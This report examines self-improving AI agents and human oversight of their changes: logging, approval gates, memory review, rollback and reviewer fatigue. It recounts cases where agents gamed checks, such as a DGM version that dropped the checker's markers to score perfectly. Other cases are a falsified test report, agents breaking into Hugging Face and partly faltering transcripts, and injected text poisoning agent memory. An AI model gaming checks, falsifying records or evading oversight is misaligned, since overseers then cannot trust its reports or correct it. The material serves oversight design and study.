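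Among the versions from the 150 rounds, version 96 scored 1.67. Its line of changes had improved the logging of tool use and tried real remedies, such as deleting invented tool results from the text. Version 114 scored a perfect 2.0 after only two changes to the original agent, but without solving the problem. It had stopped writing the markers that the checking program looked for, despite an instruction to leave them alone.

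A loop that kept only the highest-scoring version would have kept version 114 instead of version 96. In the DGM, version 114's perfect score also made it a likely parent for later versions.

The researchers noticed the problem, and no automated check flagged it. Sakana AI credits the stored lineage, which let the researchers see the code change behind the score. They don't say what made them look at this version, but a perfect score after two changes is the kind of result Wahi's canaries are meant to make people question.

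Comments in the new code describe the change as a move from text markers to a structured format, which sounds like routine tidying. A reviewer who didn't know what the markers were for might well have approved it.

The code also doesn't show why the agent made the change. Sakana AI describes the change as cheating, but the checking functions were hidden from the agent, so it may have reorganised its record without knowing how that would affect the score. The result is false either way, but the repair depends on the explanation, because hiding the checker better wouldn't prevent an accident. To tell cheating from an accident, a person would need to know what feedback and instructions the agent had when it made the change.

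### What a log has to hold

To reconstruct a change, a person needs at least six pieces of information. The table applies them to the shop's refund rule.

| Log entry | What it shows | In the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier and later text | What the change added and removed | The new rule adds 60 days for defective items |
| Parent version | Where the change started and which later versions inherited it | Three later refund rules build on this one |
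| Feedback and instructions | What prompted the change | The judge gave the kettle conversation 2 out of 10 |
| Judge's version | What the score meant at the time | The judge's instructions didn't mention the cost of refunds |
| Author | Which model, program or person wrote the text | The updater wrote it and no manager edited it |
| Time | Which tasks the agent did under the new text | The rule applied from 9:14 on Monday |

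The earlier text matters because the new text alone doesn't show deletions, such as the markers here or the tax rules in Wahi's report. The log must also keep its old entries. The version list in OpenAI's document loop could lose entries when someone reverted to an earlier prompt.

It is easy to forget to record which version of the judge gave a score, but the score means little without that information. In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) gave papers written by one AI system to several AI reviewers. One reviewer accepted 1% of them and another accepted 64%. An operator who saw only "64% accepted" in a log could easily misjudge the system that wrote the papers.

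The reviewers in this system also change over time, so each score record names the reviewers that affected it. When a new reviewer replaces an old one, the program erases the scores that depended on the old one. Erasing them is sensible for the search, because mixing two standards would mislead it. For an audit, it would be better to keep the old scores and mark them as out of date, because otherwise nobody can later work out why the loop preferred a particular version.

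Listing "the agent" as the author of a change is also too vague. In the DGM's run on Polyglot, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the code changes and o3-mini used the changed code to do the benchmark tasks. If the agent had behaved badly, an investigator would have needed to know which model did what.

Serious incidents require more information. The Decoder reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, wants investigators to establish, among other things, which safeguards were active and how the agent's reasoning developed. A log that meets legal record-keeping requirements won't necessarily contain all of this.

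### Keeping the log and the detector out of reach

Zhang and colleagues had hidden the checking functions because they found that agents gamed the score more often when the functions were visible to them. Hiding the functions protected the checking program but not the markers it relied on, because the code that wrote the markers was part of the agent. A detector is therefore secure only if the agent can't change anything the detector depends on.

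The same applies to the log. The model wrote the false test report itself, and the report looked like a record of work the agent had done. An operator can trust a record of tool use more if a separate program writes it when the tool runs and the agent has no permission to change or delete it. Otherwise, an agent that makes a bad change can also remove the evidence, intentionally or not.

Zhang and colleagues suggest exploring a design in which one part of the system can evaluate and halt the rest, and the agent can't modify that part. They didn't build this, but they ran every agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment with time limits and restricted network access, and didn't use any of the evolved agents for real software work.

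### Successors that change how they improve

Liu and colleagues use the term "improver" for the mechanism that proposes, evaluates, selects and applies changes. The DGM's agent can rewrite much of its own code, but people fixed the instructions for proposing improvements and the rules for scoring versions and choosing parents. Two systems from 2026 leave less of this fixed.

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), whose lead author also led the work on the DGM, describes an agent that can rewrite the part of itself that proposes and makes changes. The researchers tested it on tasks including predicting whether conferences had accepted research papers. Accuracy on new papers rose from 0% to 71%, though the starting agent scored zero only because its answers were in the wrong format. When the researchers kept the part that makes changes fixed, the typical run stayed at zero.

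The researchers did not let the agent change the evaluator, the test data or the underlying model, partly to prevent it from gaming the evaluation. In a side experiment, they let it rewrite the rule for choosing parents. Its average score across two kinds of task was 0.491, against 0.532 with the rule that people had written. The difference was not statistically significant, so letting the agent rewrite the rule brought no measurable benefit.

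The researchers report that, for safety, they ran the agents in sandboxes, had people oversee the experiments, and logged every prompt, tool call, output, code change, failure and evaluation result. The logs are public. The researchers acknowledge that hiding the final test tasks doesn't stop an agent from gaming the training tasks, and they warn that such systems could change far faster than people can audit them.

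The agents' own records show how quickly they make changes. One agent, without being told to, built itself a memory with dated notes. At 01:03 one night, it recorded that its latest paper reviewer was accepting 94% of papers and was right only 52% of the time. Less than three minutes later, it described the corrected prompt in a second note. A person reviewing the first note would have had little time to assess it before the second appeared. These notes are useful, but the agent can edit them, so they can't replace the researchers' log.

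Iacob and colleagues go further and let the judges change too, as with the AI reviewers above. On a test of long programming tasks, a coding agent that evolved alongside a code reviewer solved 82.1% of new problems, compared with 75.0% for one that evolved under a fixed evaluation. People still control the programs that run the scoring and a fixed set of reference judgments, such as human grades for mathematical proofs. A new judge has to do better than the old one on a test that includes these judgments.

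Their ethics statement deals mainly with misuse in scientific publishing, where automated writers could flood journals with papers. It says they submitted none of the generated papers anywhere. It doesn't discuss whether people can keep track of a system in which the agent, the part that improves it and the judges all change.

### Recording, detecting and intervening

Recording a change means keeping evidence of it. Detecting a problem means a person or program recognises it. Intervening means stopping the agent, blocking the change or restoring an earlier version. An operator can do any one of these without the others, although people often use words like "traceable" as if they covered all three.

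In the case of the missing markers, the automatic detector failed, but people found the problem by reading the record. They did not need to intervene quickly, because the agent was in a sandbox and served no customers. The main run on SWE-bench produced 80 versions in about two weeks, or roughly six a day, so someone could have read every change as it came in.

Automatic rollback would not have helped, because version 114 had a perfect score and a program monitoring the score would not have undone anything. Ren and colleagues trace the idea of rollback to work from the 1990s on systems that undid their own changes when these didn't lead to lasting gains in reward.

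In live use, the delay before someone reads the log matters more than how complete the log is. Suppose the shop's agent handles 200 conversations a day. If a bad refund rule goes live on Monday morning and the manager reads the log on Friday morning, the agent will have had 800 conversations under that rule. A complete log lets the manager find them all and see where the rule came from, but the shop has already paid the refunds. Reading the log every morning would cut the number to 200, and an approval gate could cut it to zero if the manager recognised the rule as bad.

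An alert can also shorten the delay, but only if somebody acts on it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI failed to act on several warning signs in the summer of 2026. That July, its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during an evaluation. Investigators then had to reconstruct what happened from about 1,300 transcripts, some of which the agents had partly falsified, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

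## Optional review of memory changes: Claude Managed Agents

Claude Managed Agents is a commercial platform on which companies run agents built on Anthropic's Claude models. These companies decide whether anyone reads a change to an agent's memory before the agent uses it. Anthropic launched the platform in April 2026, according to The Decoder's *Claude's new "Dreaming" feature is designed to let AI agents learn*. By the end of May, it had released three features (memory, outcomes and dreaming) that can together form a self-updating loop.

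### Memory, outcomes and dreaming

An agent on the platform normally starts each session with no record of earlier ones. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* explains how a memory store lets it keep information between sessions. The store is a folder of text files, which the agent reads and edits with the same tools it uses for other files. Several agents can share a store and read each other's notes.

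With outcomes, the operator writes a rubric that lists what the finished work must contain. A second model call, the grader, checks the work against the rubric and returns an explanation of what failed, and the agent tries again. Anthropic's *Define outcomes* sets the limit at three rounds by default and 20 at most.

Dreaming tidies the memory between sessions. According to Anthropic's *Dreams*, a dream reads a memory store and up to 100 session transcripts, then writes a new store with duplicates merged, outdated entries replaced and new lessons added. This takes minutes to a few hours. Mahes, a product manager at Anthropic, says operators can run dreams on a schedule or whenever agents finish a task.

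Mahes demonstrated dreaming on a group of agents that respond to alerts about computer systems. The dreaming process detected that several agents had started exactly 60 seconds after a spike in processor load, a pattern not visible in any single agent's session. It left a note suggesting that badly designed retries might be making the original problem worse.

### From a failed draft to a changed memory

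*Outcomes* (Nowicki and Bhat, 2026) includes the log of a full grading run. The agent had to write a one-page brief on the economics of fast chargers for electric cars. Among other things, the rubric required the brief to give a charging company's net profit or loss from its most recent annual or quarterly report and to cite the report itself.

1. The first draft cited a news article for the losses of EVgo, a charging company. It also gave no figure for demand charges, the fees for peak power use. The grader rejected it.
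2. The second draft cited a document on the US securities regulator's website, but this was a press release that EVgo had filed there. The grader rejected it too.
3. The third draft cited the annual report, and the grader passed it. The run had taken just under 13 minutes, with no human help.

The example ends there, and its agent has no memory store. If it had one, the cycle might continue like this:

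4. The agent writes a note: "Take company results from the annual report, never from a press release."
5. That night, a dream reads the note and the week's transcripts. It finds that two other agents made the same mistake, and it puts one general rule into a new store.
6. The operator, or a program the operator wrote, attaches the new store to the next morning's sessions.

Models judge the work and write the change. A person is needed only at the last step, and only if the operator wants one.

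### What the grader can't see

The grader gets the rubric and the finished work but not the agent's reasoning, so the agent's reasons for accepting a weak source can't influence the grade. A new grader reads the whole draft in every round. Nowicki and Bhat argue that an agent grading its own work wouldn't go back and check a page it had already cited.

The grader passed the third draft and declared all six citations sound, but two faults seem to have remained. According to the log, the run took place on 6 May 2026, but the annual report covered 2024. As a listed company, EVgo would have filed at least three quarterly reports since then, and the rubric required the most recent one. The passage quoted from the report was also only a table heading with no loss figure, although the rubric required each quotation to support its claim.

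Nowicki and Bhat warn that graders approve everything unless the rubric makes them produce evidence. This rubric did so in detail, and the grader still missed both points. An operator would have trouble noticing these omissions, because the platform shows the grader's explanation but hides the reasoning behind it.

Isolation also hides the agent's steps from the grader, so it can give only outcome-based feedback. Das and colleagues' monitor, which read the agent's reasoning, could catch some problems that this grader can't. The grader uses the same model as the agent, so it may well share the agent's blind spots.

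Spiral, a writing product, scores drafts against editorial principles that it takes from memory, according to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026). If an agent or a dream could edit those principles, the loop could change the rubric used to score its own work.

### When a change takes effect

In that announcement, Anthropic told operators they could let dreaming update memory automatically or review the changes first. According to the current documentation, a dream never alters the memory store it reads, and the new store it produces affects no agent until someone attaches it to a new session.

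By default, a dream's changes wait until a person or a program accepts them. The documentation describes no setting for applying dreams automatically, but an operator can get the same effect with a few lines of code. Anthropic's sample code attaches the new store as soon as the dream has finished, with no review step.

A reviewer can read the new files in the Console (Anthropic's web interface) or through a program. According to jc-aiwiki's notes on an Anthropic workshop, the Console shows the differences between the old and new text. The reviewer can also open the dream's transcript to see what it read and wrote, and can correct individual entries before attaching the store. Telling the dream to change a particular sentence generally doesn't work, because its instructions affect only its overall focus.

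Notes that agents write during their work, however, take effect without any review, because an agent can both read and write to an attached store unless the operator chooses otherwise. This also applies to a store that came from a dream, so the first agent to use the new memory could change it a minute after a manager approved it.

A June 2026 version of Anthropic's *Using agent memory* warned of a security problem with this default. Malicious text on a web page or in a customer's message could trick an agent into storing a harmful instruction, which later sessions would treat as trusted memory.

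As of November 2026, dreaming was still a research preview, and memory and outcomes were in beta, so these defaults may change.

### History, rollback, redaction and read-only stores

The platform keeps a version of a memory each time it changes. Anthropic's *Memory Versions* lists what each entry records.

| Feature | What the operator can do | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Version history | See what changed, when, and whether an agent's session, a program or a human user changed it | An agent's entry names the session but not the person who started it |
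| Rollback | Copy the text of an earlier version back into the memory | There is no restore command, so the operator has to do this for each memory |
| Redaction | Erase a leaked password or a customer's details from an old version, while keeping the record of who made the change and when | Nobody can later read in the history what that version told the agent |
| Read-only store | Stop agents from editing policies that people wrote | An agent can still write a conflicting note in another store |

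Anthropic may delete old versions after 30 days, but it always keeps the recent versions of a memory still in use. A memory that rarely changes may therefore keep its whole history, while the memories the loop rewrites most often lose their early versions first. Operators who need a longer record have to export it.

Undoing a dream is simpler, because the operator can attach the old store to new sessions again. However, Anthropic's advice on storage limits suggests moving sessions to the new store and then archiving or deleting the original. An archived store can't be unarchived or attached to new sessions, and deleting a store also deletes its history. It would be safer to keep the original until the new memory has been in use for some time. Sessions already under way can't switch stores, so to undo a dream the operator would also have to stop them or correct the files they are using.

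A read-only store would suit the shop's refund policy. The agents could keep notes elsewhere, but none could change the policy's 30 days to 60. An agent could still note that customers give refunds very high ratings, and Shao and colleagues' experiments suggest that later sessions might follow the note instead of the policy.

### What the published figures measure

In Anthropic's tests, agents' task success rate was up to 10 points higher with outcomes than with ordinary prompting, with the largest gains on the hardest tasks. Success rose by 8.4% on Word files and 10.1% on slides. These figures don't measure whether an operator could notice or stop a bad change, or the effects of dreaming.

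The figures for memory and dreaming come from customers. Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers, found in its own tests that completion rates rose about sixfold with dreaming. In Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, another customer reports 97% fewer first-pass errors and says that learning "stays under our control" because the memory is observable. But that control depends on someone reading the memory and acting on it.

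Dreaming can correct mistakes in memory. *The components of agent memory* (Anthropic, 2026), summarised in the notes *Claude Managed Agents Dreams*, describes several experiments. In one, Claude was playing the video game Pokémon Red and had recorded a building on the wrong side of a mountain. A dream compared the note with the transcript and corrected it. Claude then got past the mountain, which it never did with the wrong note or with no memory.

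This worked because the transcript showed where the building was. The same check might not help with a refund habit. In Shao and colleagues' test cases, the customers really had rated refunds highly, so a dream that checked the notes against the transcripts might confirm the bad lesson.

### Testing first and releasing slowly

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, is more cautious. Its *AGENTREL05-BP02 Facilitate reliable adaptation through evaluation-driven improvement cycles* warns against agents that modify themselves while running, because noisy feedback can make them worse and a bad update reaches every agent in use. It recommends testing each change offline before releasing it gradually.

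AWS's *AGENTOPS02-BP03 Implement agent behavior versioning and rollback capabilities* recommends starting a new version with 5 to 10% of the traffic. Operators should mark one version as known to be good, be able to restore it within five minutes, and rehearse this every three months. AWS points out that the previous version is not always safe to return to, since it might have gone live only an hour earlier.

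AWS doesn't require a person to approve each change either. Automated tests and LLM judges do much of the evaluation, an alarm can trigger a rollback, and AWS lists less manual work as a benefit. Its approach differs from a fully automatic dreaming loop mainly because AWS wants evidence before a change reaches all users. Its list of what to version includes prompts and tool permissions but doesn't name memory, so a team could follow the list closely and still overlook its agents' notes.

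Dreaming fits this advice better than ordinary memory does. Because a dream produces a separate store, an operator could attach it to one in twenty new sessions and keep the old store for the rest. The operator can't do this with the notes agents write as they work, because every session that shares the store gets them.

A gradual release limits the damage from a bad change, but a small business may be slow to detect one. With 200 conversations a day, a release to 5 to 10% of them covers 10 to 20. If one customer in fifty asks about a defective item, the chance that at least one such conversation uses the new memory on the first day is 18 to 33%, and reaching ten would take 25 to 50 days on average. Customer satisfaction would probably rise under a looser refund rule, so a release that depended on that score would go ahead.

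### Who would turn review off

Mahes says the ultimate goal is agents that improve automatically each day from the previous day's work. An operator with that goal has a reason to skip review, because a manager who doesn't read Monday's dream until Thursday holds up three days of improvements.

Waiting can also leave the new memory out of date. A dream begins by copying the old store, and agents may keep writing to the original while the dream runs and the manager reads the result. Those later notes would presumably be missing from the new store, so the operator would have to merge them by hand, attach both stores or run another dream.

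The amount of text is another reason. In one of Anthropic's experiments, agents turned about 350,000 internal files into a collection of 222 pages with 12,893 links. Even a diligent reviewer could only sample a memory of that size. One compromise is to review only the notes that every session loads. Anthropic urges caution with these notes because a mistake in them affects every session.

The decision also depends on who makes it. A development team sees completion rates rise within days and has to find time for reviews, while the cost of a bad refund note appears later, in another department's accounts. The refunds manager has a better reason to keep review on, but may not know there is a choice.

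An auditor couldn't easily tell afterwards what the team had chosen. The version history records changes to memories, but the team accepts a dream by attaching a store to a session, which doesn't change any memory. An operator who wants to prove that a person approved the new rules has to keep a separate record.

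## A person approves each rule: Agent Gym

*AGENT GYM* (Ghiasnezhad Omran, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google Cloud system with a loop in which a model writes the rules, but no rule applies until an expert in the work accepts it. The system has no option to skip this step, whereas an operator on Anthropic's platform can let agents use new memories that nobody has read. The paper's example is an agent that extracts data from invoices, checks it and decides whether to reject the invoice.

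Agent Gym's rules correct the agent's output afterwards, without changing the agent itself. Agent Gym keeps the original answer next to the corrected one.

### From a complaint to an approved rule

The expert starts the process by describing a mistake in plain language. In the shop, it would work roughly like this:

1. The manager opens the kettle conversation and writes: "This item was defective, so the customer had 60 days."
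2. A model drafts a rule. If the agent refused a refund as too late, the customer reported a defect and delivery was at most 60 days ago, the rule changes the refusal to a refund.
3. Code checks the draft's format and tests whether its conditions match the kettle conversation. If they don't, the model broadens them.
4. Code tests the conditions on a sample of past conversations. Suppose they also match a customer who dropped a toaster and called it defective. The model adds a condition to exclude that case.
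5. The manager accepts the rule, rejects it or asks for changes. A changed draft goes through the tests again.

The model gets up to three attempts to pass the tests. If unintended matches remain after that, the manager sees the draft with a warning. Ordinary code enforces this sequence, so the model can't skip a step.

Ghiasnezhad Omran and colleagues write that the process "guarantees rule correctness before human approval". This claim is too strong, because the tests establish when a rule applies but not whether its correction is right. Some rules insert a fixed value, while others call a language model to work out the new value, or to finish the job if the agent stopped too early. An expert who approves a rule that calls a model knows which invoices it will affect, but not what the model will write on them.

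Another weakness is that the test for unintended matches seems to count every other matching case as a mistake, even though some may contain the same error and need the same correction. The model can remove these matches by adding conditions such as a vendor's name or a range of amounts, which could produce a rule that fixes a general problem for only one vendor. ACE's lessons tended to be too broad, but an approver here should also check whether a rule is too narrow because it includes conditions unrelated to the reason for it.

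### Conflicts, backups and the approval record

Before saving an approved rule, Agent Gym checks it against the existing ones for duplicate identifiers, equal priorities within the same scope (the part of the output a rule affects), and overlapping scopes. When the agent runs, at most one rule per scope can fire. These checks would presumably miss conflicts between rules in different scopes, such as one that extends the refund period for defects and one that classifies most late complaints as customer damage.

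Agent Gym also makes a dated backup of all the rules before any change. Restoring a backup to remove one bad rule would also remove every rule that experts had approved since the backup, so each rule has a switch that turns it off without deleting it. This keeps the rule's history and leaves the other rules in force.

The saved record lists who approved the rule, when, for which cases, and the related section of the written business rules. A separate log shows which rules fired on each case, and the agent's original answers show what it would have told each customer without those rules.

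Ghiasnezhad Omran and colleagues advise operators to control who can approve rules and in some cases require a second approval from a senior manager. Permanent changes to the agent or to the written business rules need approval from several people. The software doesn't yet provide review queues, track how well each rule performs, or retire unneeded rules.

The evaluation of Agent Gym is limited. The public code works in one field, invoices, and includes tests of its main parts, such as the conflict checks and condition matching. It also includes a tool that compares the agent's output with known correct answers, to within two cents, but Ghiasnezhad Omran and colleagues report no accuracy figures from it and didn't study experts using the system. Agent Gym therefore shows that a compulsory approval gate is practical to build, but not whether people make good approval decisions.

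### Approval through a pull request

Software teams can add a similar approval step with tools they already use. *Build a self-improving agent*, a guide from the developer-tools company Warp, describes an agent that sorts incoming bug reports. A second agent collects corrections from the software's maintainers, who may relabel a report, reopen it or explain in a comment why the first agent was wrong. Every Monday, the second agent proposes changes to the first agent's skill file as a pull request, a request to merge changes into the shared version after review.

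In Agent Gym, people give feedback, a model writes the changes, and people decide whether to approve them. Warp tells reviewers to ask whether a change expresses a general principle or just patches one case. It also warns them not to skip the review, because a bad change that merges unnoticed creates more work than it saves.

The gate in the guide's starter text is weaker than Agent Gym's in one respect, because the ban on changing the shared version directly is only an instruction, which a model might ignore. Warp's full version also restricts what the agent can write to, and a team that copies only the starter text would need to add that restriction itself.

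### When the rules are the safeguards

*AutoSpec* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) revises a more sensitive kind of rule, the safety rules that experts wrote to block an agent's dangerous actions. It revises them using records of the agent's runs that people have marked as safe or unsafe.

Each rule combines yes-or-no conditions, such as whether an action contacts the network or reads a password. AutoSpec first finds the safe runs that the rules flagged and the unsafe runs they missed. It then uses inductive logic programming, which searches for the simplest combination of conditions that separates one group of examples from another.

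In one example, a rule flags every network call. It flags nine harmless scripts that install software, so AutoSpec adds an exception for installers. The rule also misses a script that steals passwords by an indirect route, so AutoSpec adds a second rule for actions that read passwords and contact an outside address.

Ma and colleagues tested this on 191 runs of a coding agent and 100 runs of a simulated household robot:

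| Setting | Rules | False alarms | Unsafe runs missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Written by experts | 31 | 1 |
| Coding | Revised by AutoSpec | 2 | 0 |
| Household robot | Written by experts | 0 | 35 |
| Household robot | Revised by AutoSpec | 4 | 3 |

The numbers don't fit Ma and colleagues' statement that these results come from runs AutoSpec hadn't used for the revision. The robot figures imply 52 unsafe runs, which is every unsafe robot run in the data. For coding, the experts' rules seem to have been tested on 38 unsafe runs and the revised rules on 48, so the two rows aren't strictly comparable.

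In a more informative test, AutoSpec learned rules from 70% of the runs, and Ma and colleagues tested them on the other 30%. The coding rules missed about 8% of the unsafe runs and raised no false alarms. The robot rules missed about 11%, and a fifth of their alarms were false.

No person approves the revised rules in the loop that Ma and colleagues describe. A revision takes effect if it improves the score, and the main score, F1, is:

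F1 = 2C / (2C + A + M)

C is the number of unsafe runs that the rules catch, A is the number of false alarms, and M is the number of unsafe runs that the rules miss. Suppose the current rules catch all 50 unsafe runs and raise 20 false alarms. F1 is then 100/120, or 0.83. A new exception removes five false alarms but lets two unsafe runs through. F1 rises to 96/113, or 0.85, so AutoSpec would accept the exception. An operator might well reject it if those two runs had deleted a customer database.

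This matters more for safeguards than for other rules. A bad refund rule can do only as much damage as the safeguards allow, and in PROCTOR the deterministic checks could overrule the models because no model could rewrite them. If a loop can loosen the safeguards, an error there affects everything the agent does. The evidence is also likely to be lopsided, because a user whose harmless command is blocked notices at once and complains, while an unsafe action that gets through may go unnoticed for weeks.

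AutoSpec's format offers a partial solution, though Ma and colleagues don't propose it. AutoSpec makes only four kinds of edit. Adding a condition or an exception lets more actions through, while adding a rule or removing a condition blocks more. An operator could let edits that tighten the rules take effect automatically and hold the rest for approval. Reviewers should be able to understand the edits they are asked to approve, since ten practitioners rated AutoSpec's rules 4.97 out of 5 for ease of understanding.

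The labels are harder to fix. For the experiments, people marked the runs deliberately. In live use, Ma and colleagues expect labels to come partly from users who approve or reject an agent's actions when it asks for permission. The safeguards would then depend on how carefully users read those requests. If a user approved a dangerous command without reading it, AutoSpec would count the command as safe and might write an exception for it.

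### What people catch

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was designed to ask users for permission before it runs commands or changes files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests, and describes approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a newer figure of 97%.

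Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. To test whether they are, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work with the agent, and replaced the text of one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when it appeared early in a session, but about 5% did after 50 or more requests. An automated check that uses a language model blocked 89% of the same commands.

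These results probably exaggerate the problem somewhat. The testers worked in a test environment where none of their own files were at risk. Anthropic published the study to explain why it was making the automated check the default. It didn't report how many harmless commands the check blocked during the study. In an earlier test on 52 real cases where the agent had overstepped, the check missed 17%. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

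Approving a new rule is also more like approving a plan than a command, because rules come up less often than commands and the reviewer can see what each one is for. When Claude Code presented plans for whole tasks, users rejected 39% of them. Some of those rejections may reflect taste more than scrutiny, but they show that people don't accept everything an agent proposes.

Some approval requests tell people little about what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 user reports and finds that human review contributed to the problem in 105 of them. In 80, the user had set the agent to proceed without asking, and in 31, the request didn't explain enough. For instance, a request to run a set-up script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains. Agent Gym's tests help because they identify past cases that a rule would affect, and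 those cases are easier to judge than the rule's wording.

Code review is the nearest equivalent to approving rules. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 11,429 reviews made over several months of 2025 by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests from AI agents. Between the first and last tenth of their reviews, their approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and they wrote 22% fewer comments on the code. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the period.

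Yu and colleagues think habit under a growing workload best explains the rise in approvals, but they didn't measure the code's quality, and more approvals would be reasonable if the agents had improved. Even at the end, most reviews didn't result in approval.

The larger gap may be changes that nobody reviews. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) reports that 84% of agent-written pull requests had no recorded review or were reviewed only by other agents. Some maintainers may have read the code without leaving a comment. Both studies use the same dataset, AIDev, so they aren't independent.

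Developers say they are stricter with AI-written code. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, a survey of 239 practitioners by Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), 61.1% said they required more evidence for it. If doubts remained, 43.9% would block an AI-written change, compared with 19.4% for a human-written one. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) finds some sign of this in practice, with human reviewers going through 11.8% more rounds of discussion on AI-generated code.

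But labelling code as AI-written made no statistically supported difference in an experiment that Rahman and colleagues describe. Singh and colleagues asked 385 developers whether to accept a code change labelled as the work of a human or an AI. Developers accepted more incorrect changes when the code was more complex. For rule approval, these results suggest that keeping rules short may help more than marking them as machine-written.

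Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and to discount evidence against it. Its size varies a lot. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggestions and corrected fewer of its errors when correcting them took extra effort. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared military cadets with the general public and found that 3.9% of the cadets and 9.0% of the public showed automation bias by following incorrect advice. Both groups more often made the opposite mistake of rejecting correct advice. A manager who distrusts the updater could therefore also do harm by refusing rules the shop needs.

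### Green's objection

Ben Green (2021) made the general case against relying on human approval before agents of this kind existed. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* examines 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms, for example by checking a recommendation before acting on it. Green argues that people can't reliably do what these policies ask, and that automation bias persists even after training.

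Green also argues that such policies can make matters worse. They create a false sense of security, which makes it easier to adopt a faulty algorithm, and they shift the blame for its errors to the frontline worker who was supposed to catch them. He proposes that agencies first be required to show that using the algorithm is appropriate and to provide evidence that people can oversee it as the policy assumes.

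Some of this applies less to Agent Gym, because Green was mainly concerned with people who check one recommendation after another, whereas Agent Gym's expert decides on a rule once, with test results at hand. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) recommend that reviewers record their own view before they see an AI's recommendation, because people who see the recommendation first tend to agree with it. Agent Gym's expert does this by describing the right outcome before the model drafts anything, but a manager who reads one of Claude's dreams sees the model's version first.

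Agent Gym's record shows that the refunds manager approved a rule at 4:50 on Friday, but not whether it was the fortieth that day or whether the manager looked at the test results. If the rule turns out to be bad, the manager can be held responsible for it, even though they may never have had a fair chance to catch the problem.

### How much a team can read

Whether reviewers have that chance depends partly on simple arithmetic. The share of changes that they can read is:

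share = minutes available per day / (changes per day × minutes per review)

Suppose the judge gives a bad grade to a tenth of the shop's 200 daily conversations, and the updater proposes one change for each. That makes 20 changes a day. If a careful review takes 15 minutes, reviewing them all takes five hours. A manager who can spare only one hour a day can review four of them, or 20%.

The table applies the same assumptions, one hour a day and 15 minutes per review, to loops of different speeds. The last row uses the speed at which ACE built its playbook, one attempt every 27 seconds, and assumes an eight-hour day with one change per attempt.

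| Loop | Changes per day | Review time needed per day | Share the manager can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pull request a week, as in Warp's guide | 0.2 | 3 minutes | 100% |
| The shop's updater | 20 | 5 hours | 20% |
| A loop at ACE's speed | about 1,067 | 267 hours | 0.4% |

The fastest loop would need 33 people who did nothing but review. The shop could realistically add reviewers, but a loop that fast would have to slow down or run without full review.

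With a strict approval gate, the shop's unread changes pile up by 16 a day. The manager will be tempted to clear them by spending three minutes on each instead of 15. That may stop no more bad changes than reading a fifth of all changes carefully and letting the rest go live unread. If a careful review catches 70% of bad changes, reading a fifth stops 14% of the bad ones. If a hurried review catches 13.6%, the rate among Anthropic's testers, reading every change stops about as many. The 70% is invented and the testers had a different task, but the example shows why a log with an approval for every change can be misleading.

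Operators may not notice when they reach this point. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls it "oversight saturation" and warns that it can set in long before anything visibly fails.

### Grouping, sampling and ranking

The manager could save time by reviewing related changes together. If the shop's 20 changes concern five rules, they could compare the old and new versions of each rule instead of reading 20 separate edits. At 20 minutes per rule, this would take 100 minutes instead of 300, so an hour would cover three of the five. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend reviewing a completed unit of work as a whole, because people can judge related actions better together.

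But a manager can miss a bad change in a group of good ones, and the experiment by Singh and colleagues suggests that people miss more errors as the material gets more complex. It would be better to group changes by the rule they affect than by the day they arrived, and to let the manager reject one change without rejecting the whole group.

Another option is for the manager to read a random sample. If the manager reads four of the 20 changes each day, each bad change has a 20% chance of being among them. With one bad change a day, the manager would take five days on average to find the first, and would have an 11% chance of finding none in ten days. Sampling is therefore a poor way to stop a particular change, but a good way to estimate how often the loop makes bad ones. If the manager finds two bad changes in a week's sample of 20, the shop could stop all further changes until someone finds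 out why.

Sampling can also test the reviewers. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors among the items for review, much as Wahi planted impossible test cases for agents. The shop could add an obviously bad refund rule to the queue once a week and block it from going live. If the manager approves it, they should take a break or let someone else review. Mitchell and colleagues warn that planting errors is a form of workplace surveillance and that employers could misuse the results to rate performance. Yu and colleagues suggest a milder check, where a second person looks at long runs of approvals by the same reviewer. They also recommend rotating reviewers.

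Ranking changes by risk makes the best use of a fixed hour of review. Suppose three of the 20 changes affect payments or safety rules. The manager reads those three in 45 minutes and spends the last 15 on one of the other 17, picked at random. The manager therefore reviews every high-risk change and about 6% of the rest.

This works only if the ranking is right. If a language model does the ranking, the operator again depends on an automated judge, which can let a harmful change past the manager. A deterministic check is safer where the rules are structured. Agent Gym's rules specify which parts of the output they alter, so a program can hold every rule that alters a payment for approval. Free-form notes are harder to sort, because a note that customers rate refunds highly can affect payments without mentioning them. Before the loop starts, the operator also has to decide which changes always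 need approval and keep that list where the loop can't edit it.

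## Changes authorised in advance: EU law and US medical device rules

A shop can decide for itself which rule changes need a person's approval, but a company that sells a medical device in the United States or a high-risk AI system in the European Union must complete an assessment before the product goes on sale and another after any big enough change. An agent that rewrites its own rules could therefore need a new assessment every day. Both legal systems let the company avoid this by describing a range of future changes at the start. The first assessment covers those changes, and any change within the range needs no further review.

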